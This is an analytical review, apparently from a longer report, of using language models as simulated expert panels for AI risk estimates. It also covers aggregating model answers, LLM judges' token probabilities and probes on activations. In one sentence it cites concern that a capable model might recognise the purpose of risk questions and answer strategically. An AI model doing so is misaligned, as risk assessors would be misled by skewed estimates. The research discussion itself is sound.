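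IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a variant with two rounds of private estimates and a discussion in between. For each quantity, each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the bounds. The organisers combine the second-round answers mathematically.

Both methods are slow and expensive. Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a three-round Delphi study takes three to four months, and that experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) mentions studies that lost over 90% of their participants, and warns that facilitators can bias a panel by how they summarise its views. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), the ransomware study behind the ransom case, used IDEA. The researchers approached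 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, and those 50 estimates covered only one of the study's nine attack scenarios.

### The same procedure with a model

The version by Lorenz and Fritz has five steps.

1. The analyst writes five personas, each with a professional background and a way of approaching problems. For the ransomware questions they were a defensive security specialist, a malware reverse engineer, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.
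2. The software gives each persona the question and the evidence separately. The model returns an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons.
3. The model, now in the role of mediator, summarises the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values. It does not name the experts or recommend a figure.
4. Each persona reads the summary and revises or confirms its estimate.
5. The software combines the final estimates, using the mean for most quantities and the median for skewed ones.

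Repeating the ransomware study this way with GPT-5.1 took about 11 minutes and cost $10.94. Because the same model generates every expert's answers, the personas are the only deliberate source of variety.

### Predicting benchmark scores

Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on numbers that other researchers had already measured. Three benchmarks measure how often AI agents succeed at security tasks. Cybench has results for 20 agents on 40 hacking puzzles, CyberGym for 23 agents on 1,507 software flaws, and BountyBench for 10 agents on detecting, exploiting and patching flaws in real systems. Lorenz and Fritz hid one success rate at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the other results and short descriptions of the agents. Errors in the table are in percentage points.

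| Benchmark | GPT-5.1: correlation | GPT-5.1: average error | Opus 4.1: correlation | Opus 4.1: average error | Error from guessing the mean of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97 | 5.7 | 0.95 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97 | 4.5 | 0.98 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91 | 5.6 | 0.93 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

Two open models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well. Llama 4 Maverick, the only one of the five models without extended reasoning, had a correlation of just 0.74 on Cybench.

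The BountyBench correlations make the panels look better than they were. Agents detect at most 12.5% of the flaws but patch up to 90%, so predicting from the type of task alone gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type of task, the panels' average correlation was 0.71.

When Lorenz and Fritz withheld the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation within a type of task fell to 0.30 on BountyBench, −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. The negative values are probably a side effect of hiding one result at a time. If n results add up to S and the hidden one is x, the mean of the others is (S − x)/(n − 1), which is lower when x is higher. A panel that always guessed this mean would get a correlation of exactly −1. Restoring the agents' names produced most of the improvement, while describing the benchmark alone hardly helped.

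One expert's reasons show how the panel used the models' names. The expert placed GPT-4o above o3-mini, which had scored 22.5%, and below Claude Opus 4, which had scored 38%, and settled on about 30%. This takes knowledge of the models, but it is interpolation between neighbouring results on the same test. On CyberGym, the panels did worst when they had to extrapolate because the hidden agent was better than every agent they could see. Estimating the risk from future AI systems usually requires the same kind of extrapolation. The simple baselines ignore the names, so it isn't clear how much better the panels did than someone with a public ranking of the same models would have done.

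The models were not just remembering published scores. Without the other agents' results, GPT-5.1's Cybench estimates were off by 18.9 points on average and Opus 4.1's by 13.4. On results published after each model's training data ended, the panels' errors were 5.3 and 6.7 points, only slightly higher than on the full set. These experiments used a single round of estimates, so they provide no evidence that the mediator or the revision helps.

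### Comparison with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies of human experts, using both rounds. In the first study, which Malcolm Murray and four co-authors published in March 2025, experts estimated an attacker's chance of developing working malware with help from AI systems of increasing ability. GPT-5.1's panel differed from one of the two human panels by an average of 5.0 points, and Opus 4.1's differed from that same human panel by 12.8. The two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1's panel must have differed from the other human panel by at least 11.6. How closely a simulated panel matches human experts therefore depends on which experts it is compared with.

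In the ransomware study, the simulated panels were close to the human experts on probabilities but not on open-ended counts. These are the median final estimates for the most capable AI:

| Quantity | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the two rows gives about 8,400 attempts a year for GPT-5.1, 12,000 for the human experts and 157,500 for Opus 4.1. The panels' explanations don't account for this gap, since both models' explanations included the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and market saturation. Lorenz and Fritz also had a model label 1,862 human and simulated explanations by type of reasoning. After accounting for the panel and the question, these labels explained only about 2% of the variation in the estimates.

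In the third study, Bamber and colleagues (2019) asked experts how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the simulated panels tracked the human medians at short horizons and diverged at long ones, but the match at short horizons is loose. For 2050 under strong warming, both models estimated about 65 mm, while the human median was 120 mm. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

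Some of the agreement near known baselines is also easy to achieve. Every expert in the ransomware study received the same figures for a world without AI. A model that just repeated those figures would come close to the human estimates wherever people expected AI to make little difference.

### What the tests can and cannot show

Lorenz and Fritz propose two conditions that a reliable estimator must meet for quantities with no observable answer. It must be accurate on similar quantities that people can check, and its estimates must move in the right direction when someone adds or removes relevant evidence. They treat agreement with experts and relevant reasoning as supporting evidence, because experts can be wrong.

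Failing either condition rules an estimator out, but two estimators can meet both and still disagree widely. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 did about equally well on all three benchmarks, yet their estimates imply numbers of ransomware attempts that differ by a factor of 19. At least one model must be far off, and the benchmark results don't show which.

A model can also revise its forecast in a plausible direction but by the wrong amount. When Lorenz and Fritz added ice-sheet observations from after 2018 to the briefing, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. Its estimate for 2300 under strong warming fell from 1,178 to 941 mm. The new data covered only a few years and differed from the earlier trend by 0.1 or 0.2 mm per ice sheet, less than their margins of error. A drop of a fifth seems large for so little evidence, and Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that its size is right.

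### Why a narrow panel is not a sure one

In the first round of the repeat of the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points. After mediation, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. Looking only at one model's final round would make the experts appear to agree almost perfectly, even though switching models would have changed the answer about nine times as much as switching personas.

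Revision can narrow a panel without making it more accurate. Suppose five personas estimate 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 50%, and each then moves four fifths of the way towards the mean, to 38%, 39%, 40%, 41% and 42%. The spread shrinks by 80% but the mean stays at 40%, so if the true value is 60%, the panel is as wrong as before. Human experts also move towards each other. By the measure Lorenz and Fritz use, the human panel kept about 75% of its first-round spread, compared with about 80% for GPT-5.1's panel and 39% for Opus 4.1's. GPT-5.1's panel started with much less spread, 0.10 compared with 0.73 for the human experts.

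The personas' expertise made little difference either. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five security specialists in the malware study with five identical "superforecasters", GPT-5.1's estimates changed by 3.0 points on average and Opus 4.1's by 1.9. Some of that may be variation between runs.

The simulated experts' ranges are an unreliable measure of uncertainty. They contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as confidence intervals and recommend looking at the first-round spread and at disagreement between models.

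An earlier experiment gives weak support for using disagreement as a warning sign. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) ran a panel of 50 GPT-4o-mini experts on 100 Metaculus questions for up to five rounds. The panel tended to get questions wrong when its experts disagreed more (p = 0.053). The procedure stopped once the standard deviation of the experts' answers fell below 10 percentage points. It also gave more weight to experts whose answers changed less between rounds, so an expert who was consistently wrong would count for more than one who corrected a mistake.

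### Lower variance and falling risk

Murray and colleagues also compared their nine human experts with five personas run on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran a single round because a second had not noticeably changed the quality of the estimates. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70%. They also varied less than the human estimates, which could mean real agreement or personas that were too similar.

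Murray and colleagues describe the simulated experts as conservative, but that doesn't seem to be true of models in general. When Lorenz and Fritz asked Opus 4.1, from the same company, about the same scenario with different prompts, it estimated several times as many attackers as the human experts did.

Narrow ranges can also lower the estimated risk itself. For quantities without a natural upper limit, the study uses a PERT distribution, whose mean is

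(a + 4m + b)/6

where a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. Suppose that without AI an attack most likely costs the victim $1 million, but could cost anywhere from $0.5 million to $10 million. The mean is $2.42 million. A simulated expert then estimates that AI raises the most likely cost to $1.2 million, with a range of $0.8 million to $1.6 million. The mean is now $1.2 million, so the expected damage has halved even though the expert thinks a typical attack has become more harmful.

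Something similar happened in two of the nine scenarios, espionage by the most capable attackers and ransomware against large companies, where the estimated risk was lower with current AI than without any AI. The model's output included the argument that AI tools might hinder these attackers, but Murray and colleagues also attribute part of the drop to ranges that were narrower and more symmetric than the baseline ones.

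The simulated experts' estimates of total risk also sometimes fell as the AI system became more capable, while the human experts' estimates rose steadily. Each question described a system that could solve a given benchmark task and all the easier ones, so the estimated risk should never fall as the hardest task gets harder. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model's estimates may have reflected how relevant each task was to the attack, or a more accurate ordering of the tasks by difficulty than the official ranking. Even if the second explanation is right, the answers are inconsistent, because the more capable system can do everything the less capable one can, whatever the true order of difficulty.

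A third suggestion is that the human experts may have given rising estimates because they saw all the tasks together. If so, the capability levels should go in one prompt, like other related quantities. Lorenz and Fritz kept each simulated expert's earlier answers in the conversation, and in the malware study their panels' estimates did rise with difficulty.

### Replacing human experts

The best argument for simulated experts is that there are too few real ones. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, tried language models because so few people know both AI and the relevant field of risk. A full set of risk models needs thousands of estimates, which analysts have to update as AI improves. A simulated panel can repeat the whole exercise with one assumption changed, which no human panel would have time for.

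Human panels are also an imperfect standard. In the ransomware study, one expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed simulated expert panels. Some worried that little evidence supports them, but there was also strong interest in testing them. The paper raises the problem of circularity, since a language model would be estimating the danger from systems built much like itself. Its training data could bias the result, and a more capable model might recognise the purpose of the questions and answer strategically. Policymakers may also trust a human panel more, even if it is no more accurate. The paper favours hybrid panels and more validation, and gives comparing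 different models a higher research priority than comparing prompts.

Results from other surveys are less encouraging than the ransomware study's. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) gave several models the same expert personas and a set of security questions. The models' answers agreed only weakly with those of six human experts and only moderately with each other. The human experts also disagreed widely with each other, so low agreement with them doesn't show the models were wrong. The paper recommends simulated experts for exploring a topic and generating hypotheses, but not as substitutes for individual experts.

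For now, it seems reasonable to use a simulated panel for a first pass through a large risk model. The panel can reveal ambiguous questions, as in the ransom case, and show which quantities affect the result most. Human experts can then focus on those quantities, especially open-ended counts and long-range estimates, where simulated panels have been least consistent.

### Combining different models

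Averaging helps when errors cancel out, and a single model's errors mostly don't. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this on 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. They then split each error into a part common to all of a model's answers to that question and a part that varied between answers. The expected squared error of an average of N answers is

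μ² + A + B/N

where μ is the model's overall bias, A is the variance of the common part across questions and B is the variance of the rest. More answers reduce only the last term. In the typical model, the common part made up 90.6% of the variance, so the correlation ρ between two answers was 0.906. The number of independent answers that N correlated ones are worth is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

which for 30 answers gives 1.10. Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591, and 30 of those would be worth 1.65.

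A team of 30 copies of one model therefore reduced the error by only 1.7% in the median case. Three rounds of debate cut the disagreement within teams by 93% but barely changed the error the copies shared. Models that revised their answers alone improved at least as much as those that debated. Giving each copy different instructions, the study's closest equivalent to personas, seemed to help, but the gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

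Teams that mixed five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams of a single model, but none of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly better than a team of the best model alone. Most of the models were small, and all ran without extended reasoning, so the exact figures may not apply to the best current models.

There is some evidence that discussion between different frontier models improves forecasts. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had groups of three models forecast 202 Metaculus questions, read each other's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. They scored each group's median forecast by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so lower is better.

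| Group | Information | Before discussion | After discussion | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Same for all three | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for all three | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | Different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

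Only one of the four changes is significant, and multiplying its p-value by four to allow for the number of tests gives 0.068. The mixed groups had lower losses than the single-model groups even before discussion, by 0.024 and 0.042. Schneider and Schramm don't test these differences, but the differences are at least as large as the gains from discussion. Taking the median of different models' forecasts without any discussion may provide much of the benefit.

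Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, even when their providers and architectures differ. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

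A weaker model can still be worth adding if its errors are different enough, as the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out. Suppose the better of two unbiased forecasters has an error variance of 1 and the other's typical error is 30% larger, for a variance of 1.69. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of their average is

(1 + 1.69 + 2 × 0.3 × 1.3)/4 = 0.87

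which is better than either forecaster alone. With a correlation of 0.9 it is 1.26, and the better forecaster should work alone. This may be part of the reason why Metaculus's team of its ten best bots did so much better than the team of all 274. To decide which models to combine, an analyst needs their errors on the same resolved questions, because accuracy scores alone don't show how much the errors overlap.

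When a quantity has not been observed, the estimates' errors can't be compared, and averaging the estimates can hide a serious disagreement. The two simulated panels estimated the number of ransomware attackers at 27 and 175, and neither panel's reasoning supports the mean of 101. Running the risk model separately with each estimate is more informative because it shows whether the decision changes.

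## Stated numbers, token probabilities and knowledge the answer does not show

One model can yield several numbers for one question, because the software can take a score from the answer's text, from the token probabilities behind that text or from repeated runs. All of these may leave out information the model contains.

### Reading a score three ways

Suppose a judge rates two essays from 1 to 5, and its token probabilities just before it writes each score are as follows:

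| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 3.35 |
| B | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3.70 |

At temperature 0, the judge outputs 3, the most probable score, for both essays. Weighting each score by its probability gives essay B a rating 0.35 points higher than the other essay's.

Repeated runs at temperature 1 can estimate the same averages without access to the probabilities, but it takes many runs. With one run per essay, B scores higher 43% of the time, A scores higher 27% of the time, and otherwise they tie. Even with ten runs per essay, the averages tie or come out in the wrong order nearly a quarter of the time. Lowering the temperature does not help, because it moves probability towards 3. At temperature 0.5, the averages over many runs would be 3.42 and 3.56, less than half as far apart as at temperature 1.

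Token probabilities take some care to read. The model may put some probability on tokens that aren't scores, so the software should divide by the total for the permitted scores. One verdict can also have several spellings. When Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, had models judge whether a solution was correct, they computed

p(yes) = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

where each P adds up all the tokens that express that verdict. Scales that end at 5 or 9 are convenient because each score is a single digit. A number like 73 may take two tokens, and its probability is then the probability of "7" times the probability of "3" after "7".

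To get a forecast from a model, it is better to ask for a probability and average the figures the model might write than to ask "Will it happen, yes or no?" and use p(yes). If the model's best estimate is 70%, "yes" is the right one-word answer every time, so p(yes) could reasonably be close to 1.

### When the average does better

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested whether averaging improves a judge's accuracy. GPT-4o and three small open models had to pick the better response from pairs that were already labelled. A correct choice earned one point and a tie earned half. The table shows percentage accuracy on one test set, RewardBench, when the judge scored each response separately from 1 to 9.

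| Judge | Most likely score, with reasoning | Average, with reasoning | Most likely score, no reasoning | Average, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 79.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4 | 63.8 | 62.7 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3 | 64.6 | 66.0 | 75.2 |

Over all their tests, including ones where the judge saw both responses at once, the average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

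Without reasoning, almost all of the gain from averaging comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and on those pairs the averages picked the better response 72% of the time. Since a tie counts as half correct, breaking ties adds 0.17 × (72 − 50), or 3.7 of the 4.0 percentage points gained. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 of 7.1 points. Averaging should therefore help most when software ranks or compares items, and may add little when each item only has to pass a threshold well away from its score.

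A longer scale did not solve the problem. When Wang and Choi's team moved from a 9-point scale to a 99-point scale, GPT-4o's ties rose to 20%, probably because models favour round numbers. Llama's ties fell from 35% to 24%, but its most likely scores were no more accurate.

Probabilities also help when a judge changes its verdict with the order of the responses. In one test, Llama compared each pair in both orders and could declare a tie. Combining the two verdicts gave 56.7% accuracy, while combining the probabilities and then picking a winner gave 73.1%. If the judge prefers A with a probability of 0.9 in one order and B with a probability of 0.55 in the other, the verdicts cancel out but the combined probabilities still favour A.

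Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that probability-weighted scores usually did better than single written ones. When they combined several judges' distributions, with weights that varied from item to item, the combination did better than the strongest single judge in 12 of 16 settings, with an average gain of 0.039 in rank correlation.

### How reasoning hides the spread

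In the table above, averaging helped much less when the judge wrote out its reasoning first, because reasoning narrowed the distribution of scores. On a 0-to-1 scale, GPT-4o's scores on RewardBench had an average standard deviation of 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it.

The narrowing need not mean that the judge's overall verdict is more certain. Suppose half of a judge's runs notice an error in an essay and lead almost certainly to a 2, while the other half miss it and lead almost certainly to a 4. The token probabilities in any one run show hardly any spread. Across many runs, though, the average is 3 and the standard deviation is 1. In general,

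Var(score) = E[Var(score | reasoning)] + Var(E[score | reasoning])

The first term is the spread that remains after the model has written its reasoning, and the second is the spread between different lines of reasoning. Token probabilities from a single run don't measure the second term, but repeated runs with fresh reasoning capture both.

Wang and colleagues' results don't show that judges should stop reasoning, because they did not test averages over many reasoned runs. They tested models from 2024 and used one prompt per setting, which asked for a brief explanation. Some small models also needed reasoning to choose directly between two responses. Without it, Prometheus fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on a second test set, MT-Bench.

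### What the interfaces allow

For some of the most capable closed models, repeated runs are the only way to see the distribution. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not return token probabilities, accept a custom temperature or let developers turn reasoning off. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, a model page for Amazon's cloud customers, lists similar limits. Reasoning is always on, and the temperature must be 1 or left unset. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* says that developers also get an error if they write the opening words of the model's answer, which used to be a convenient way to make the score the next token. Repeated sampling still works at the fixed temperature.

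Slightly older models support token probabilities inconsistently. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reported that GPT-5.4 returned the 20 most probable tokens with reasoning off, but the mini version did not. Another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports that those two models returned an empty list when the request enforced a JSON schema.

Software that relies on token probabilities therefore needs a fallback. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) has several judges grade reasoning from 1 to 5. It uses the probability-weighted average when token probabilities are available and the written whole number otherwise. This is a sensible way to keep a program running, but it can put two different measurements in one column. Under the first method, a judge would give the two essays 3.35 and 3.70. Under the second, a judge with identical probabilities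 would give both a 3. The software should record which method produced each score.

### Two known numbers and a wrong comparison

Averaging extracts more information from an answer, but a different question may show that the model had relevant information it did not use. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models to compare quantities such as river lengths, building heights and city populations. One question, for example, was whether the Danube is longer than the Nile. They also asked the models for each quantity separately. The models would have been right substantially more often if they had compared their own numbers.

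Instead, their choices often followed other cues. The order of the two names mattered most. The smallest Qwen3 model was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model chose more often. Models also tended to choose the more famous item and, to a lesser extent, the one more closely associated with words like "longest".

These cues are hard to separate from knowledge. Mount Everest, for example, is famous because it is the tallest mountain. Lehmann and colleagues therefore built a set of questions in which each cue pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, regardless of the other cues. All the cues still affected the models' choices. For the smallest models, a simple statistical formula based on the cues predicted those choices better than the models' own numbers did.

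Larger models did better on the comparisons, but not always because they had more knowledge. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave more accurate numbers than much bigger models, yet did worse on the comparisons. The largest models were more likely to answer in line with their own numbers when those were far apart or accurate. This is reasonable, because fame may be a better guide than two rough estimates that are nearly equal.

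Written reasoning raised the Qwen3 models' accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points, but their choices still often contradicted their numbers. In many of the reasoning texts that Lehmann and colleagues read, the model seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it.

To find out which of two risks is greater, users should therefore ask the model for both estimates and compare them with software. The experiment used models with at most 32 billion parameters and questions about established facts, so the best current models may make this mistake much less often.

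### Confidence and commitment

Stated confidence can also reflect a model's commitment to its answer more than the answer's chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". The confidence question did not mention this later choice.

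The ratings predicted the choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right. Kumaran measured both with AUROC, which is 0.5 for a useless rating and 1 for a perfect one. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, the AUROC for the choice was 0.16 higher on average than the AUROC for correctness. For token probabilities, the two AUROCs were about equal. In the four models that answered without reasoning, token probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than numerical ratings did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68.

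A gap like this could arise even if the ratings were only the model's best estimates of correctness. Suppose a model gives the user every answer it rates above 70 and withholds the rest. The ratings then predict perfectly which answers it gives, but they can't predict correctness perfectly, because some answers rated 90 will be wrong.

To address this objection, Kumaran removed the part of each rating that the token probabilities could predict. If the ratings were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should have predicted nothing. For ratings on a scale of verbal labels, the remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). The check assumes that token probabilities capture nearly all the evidence about correctness that the ratings contain, which seems fair for models that answer immediately.

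The assumption is weaker for reasoning models, because much of their uncertainty lies in which line of reasoning they follow. Their ratings also predicted the choice better than they predicted correctness. But in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare the two, the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better than the token probabilities did. Stated confidence may therefore be the best number available from a reasoning model. It still needs checking against outcomes, because a model standing by an answer is weak evidence that the answer is right. The questions had known answers, so it isn't clear how far these results apply to forecasts.

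### Probes

Researchers with access to a model's internals can examine them instead of relying on its answer. As a language model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that uses activations to predict something, such as whether an answer is correct.

To train one, a researcher collects the activations for many answers already marked right or wrong and fits a weight to each number in the list. A typical linear probe then computes

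p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

for a new answer, where h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. The language model itself does not change. Outside the companies that build them, people can use probes only on models with downloadable weights.

Kumaran trained two probes on the same Gemma 4 activations, taken just after the model's answer. One predicted whether the model would later give that answer to the user, with an AUROC of about 0.94. The other predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC of only about 0.66, no better than the confidence ratings and token probabilities combined.

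*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to estimate the probability that an LLM judge's verdict was right. The judges reasoned before giving a verdict. The table shows calibration error for one judge, Qwen 32B (lower is better). "Agreement" is the share of ten runs that gave the most common verdict.

| Test set | Stated confidence | Agreement | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
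| PPE Correctness | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| JudgeBench | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probe did best on new examples from PPE, the collection it was trained on, and on JudgeBench, which was not used in training. It also needed only one run rather than ten. It did worst on RewardBench, where the questions were easier. The judges usually answered these correctly, so their high stated confidence happened to fit, while the probe's confidence estimates were too low.

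Some of the probe's advantage probably comes from its training data. It learned from thousands of verdicts marked right or wrong, whereas Radharapu and colleagues used the judge's stated confidence without adjusting it. Adjusting it with the same data might have narrowed the gap.

Gulati and Wunder ran a harder test that compared a probe with the judge's own p(yes) from the same prompt. In one of their six experiments, Gemma 3 got about 80 of 1,319 school maths problems wrong. Reviewing the 5% of answers with the lowest p(yes) would have caught 21 of those errors, compared with 39 for the 5% with the lowest probe scores. With 5% of answers reviewed, the probe caught more errors in all six experiments, by a median of 7.4 percentage points.

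AUROC may not show such a difference because it covers the whole ranking, including answers nobody would have time to review. For Qwen2.5 on the same problems, AUROC did not differ significantly between the probe (0.858) and p(yes) (0.873), but the probe caught 40% of the errors in the first 5% of answers, compared with 31% for p(yes).

When Gulati and Wunder trained the probe on one set of maths problems and tested it on another, its AUROC fell in all six cases, and p(yes) beat it in five. On MATH, the harder set, Llama's probe reached 0.865 when trained on MATH but only 0.595 when trained on the school problems. The model's numerical precision and the maximum length of its replies also differed between the two sets, so the change of problems may not be the only cause of the drop. Radharapu and colleagues' probes may have transferred better because they were trained on more varied material.

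A probe may also learn how wrong answers tend to look rather than what makes them wrong. Gulati and Wunder trained a classifier on seven surface features, such as the solution's length and the number of digits in it. For Llama on MATH, the classifier scored 0.771 even when trained on the other problem set, higher than both p(yes) and the transferred probe. Perhaps long, rambling solutions are more often wrong. Surface features can help in choosing which answers to review, but they are not evidence that the model knew the right answer.

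### Facts the model doesn't produce

It takes more than spotting errors to show that a model knows the right answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore tested whether models could pick out the right answer from many plausible wrong ones. They measured knowledge of a fact as

K = (pairs ranked correctly) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

and compared two ways of ranking the answers. One used the model's token probabilities, including the probability of "True" when the model assessed a proposed answer. The other used a probe. If the probe gives a clearly higher K than any score based on token probabilities, they say that the model has hidden knowledge.

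One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The candidates included two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The probability of writing each answer ranked three of the eight pairs correctly, the probability of "True" ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight.

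Gekhman and colleagues repeated this with about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each generated 1,000 answers per question. On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best score based on token probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

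Knowledge that a model's answers do not show is hard to use. The models answered 21.2% of the questions correctly when they wrote the most probable token at each step. Letting the probe choose from the 1,000 generated answers raised accuracy to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates, but ensuring that requires knowing the answer in advance.

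The evidence for hidden knowledge has some limits. Under the paper's definition, knowledge is hidden only if the probe beats every possible score based on token probabilities, but Gekhman and colleagues could test only three. The probe was also trained on other questions about the same four kinds of fact, so it may have picked up general signs of a correct author or record label. A better prompt might have brought out some of the same knowledge without a probe.

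Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for knowledge that the right context can bring out, which allowed them to include closed models. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the start of a Wikipedia article, cut off just before the fact, and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. They then asked four questions about the fact without that context. Two of the questions reversed the direction, for example by asking which band played its first gig at a certain club instead of where the band played its first gig.

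The most capable models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the 2,150 facts by this test. But without reasoning, they failed to recall 25% to 33% of them. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly.

The definitions explain some of the gap between storage and recall. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as recalled only if the model passed all four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would appear to store 99% of the facts and recall 66%. The definitions can't explain the whole gap, because failures were concentrated in obscure facts and reversed questions. The recovery with reasoning is also unlikely to be mainly luck, because Calderon and colleagues asked each question eight times and required more than half of the gradable answers to be right.

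Reasoning seems to help models recall facts in two ways, according to *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026). The extra tokens allow more computation regardless of their content, and writing down related facts can lead the model to the answer. If those facts are invented, the final answer is also more likely to be false, so it is worth checking the facts in a model's reasoning before relying on its forecast.

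A forecast differs from a stored fact because the outcome is not in the training data. The model may still have learned relevant information, such as how often similar events have happened, but a prompt can fail to elicit it.

### Why a new prompt scores better

A model may score better after a change of prompt because the new prompt supplied information, or because the analyst tried many prompts and picked one that did well by chance. So a better score doesn't prove that the model knew more than it had shown, although people often read it that way.

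Suppose an analyst tries 20 new prompts for forecasting whether regulators will approve drugs. The best prompt lowers the Brier score from 0.20 to 0.17 on 100 past applications too recent to be in the model's training data. That prompt includes the approval rate for such applications, about 70%, and an instruction to go through the trial results before answering.

Luck is the easiest explanation to test. If the difference between two prompts has a standard deviation of 0.10 per question, as it did for the two nearly equivalent prompts in the 2024 forecasting experiment, the average difference over 100 questions has a standard error of 0.01. The best of 20 prompts that make no real difference would appear to gain about 0.019, assuming their errors are independent. The analyst's gain of 0.03 is probably not all luck, but a good part of it could be.

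Running the old and winning prompts, unchanged, on new questions tests whether the gain came from luck. If it did, the gain should disappear, apart from ordinary variation. The old prompt has to be run again because its first score may have been low by chance. The same problem arises with probes, which have many settings to choose from. Gulati and Wunder avoided it by fixing one configuration in advance and using it in every experiment.

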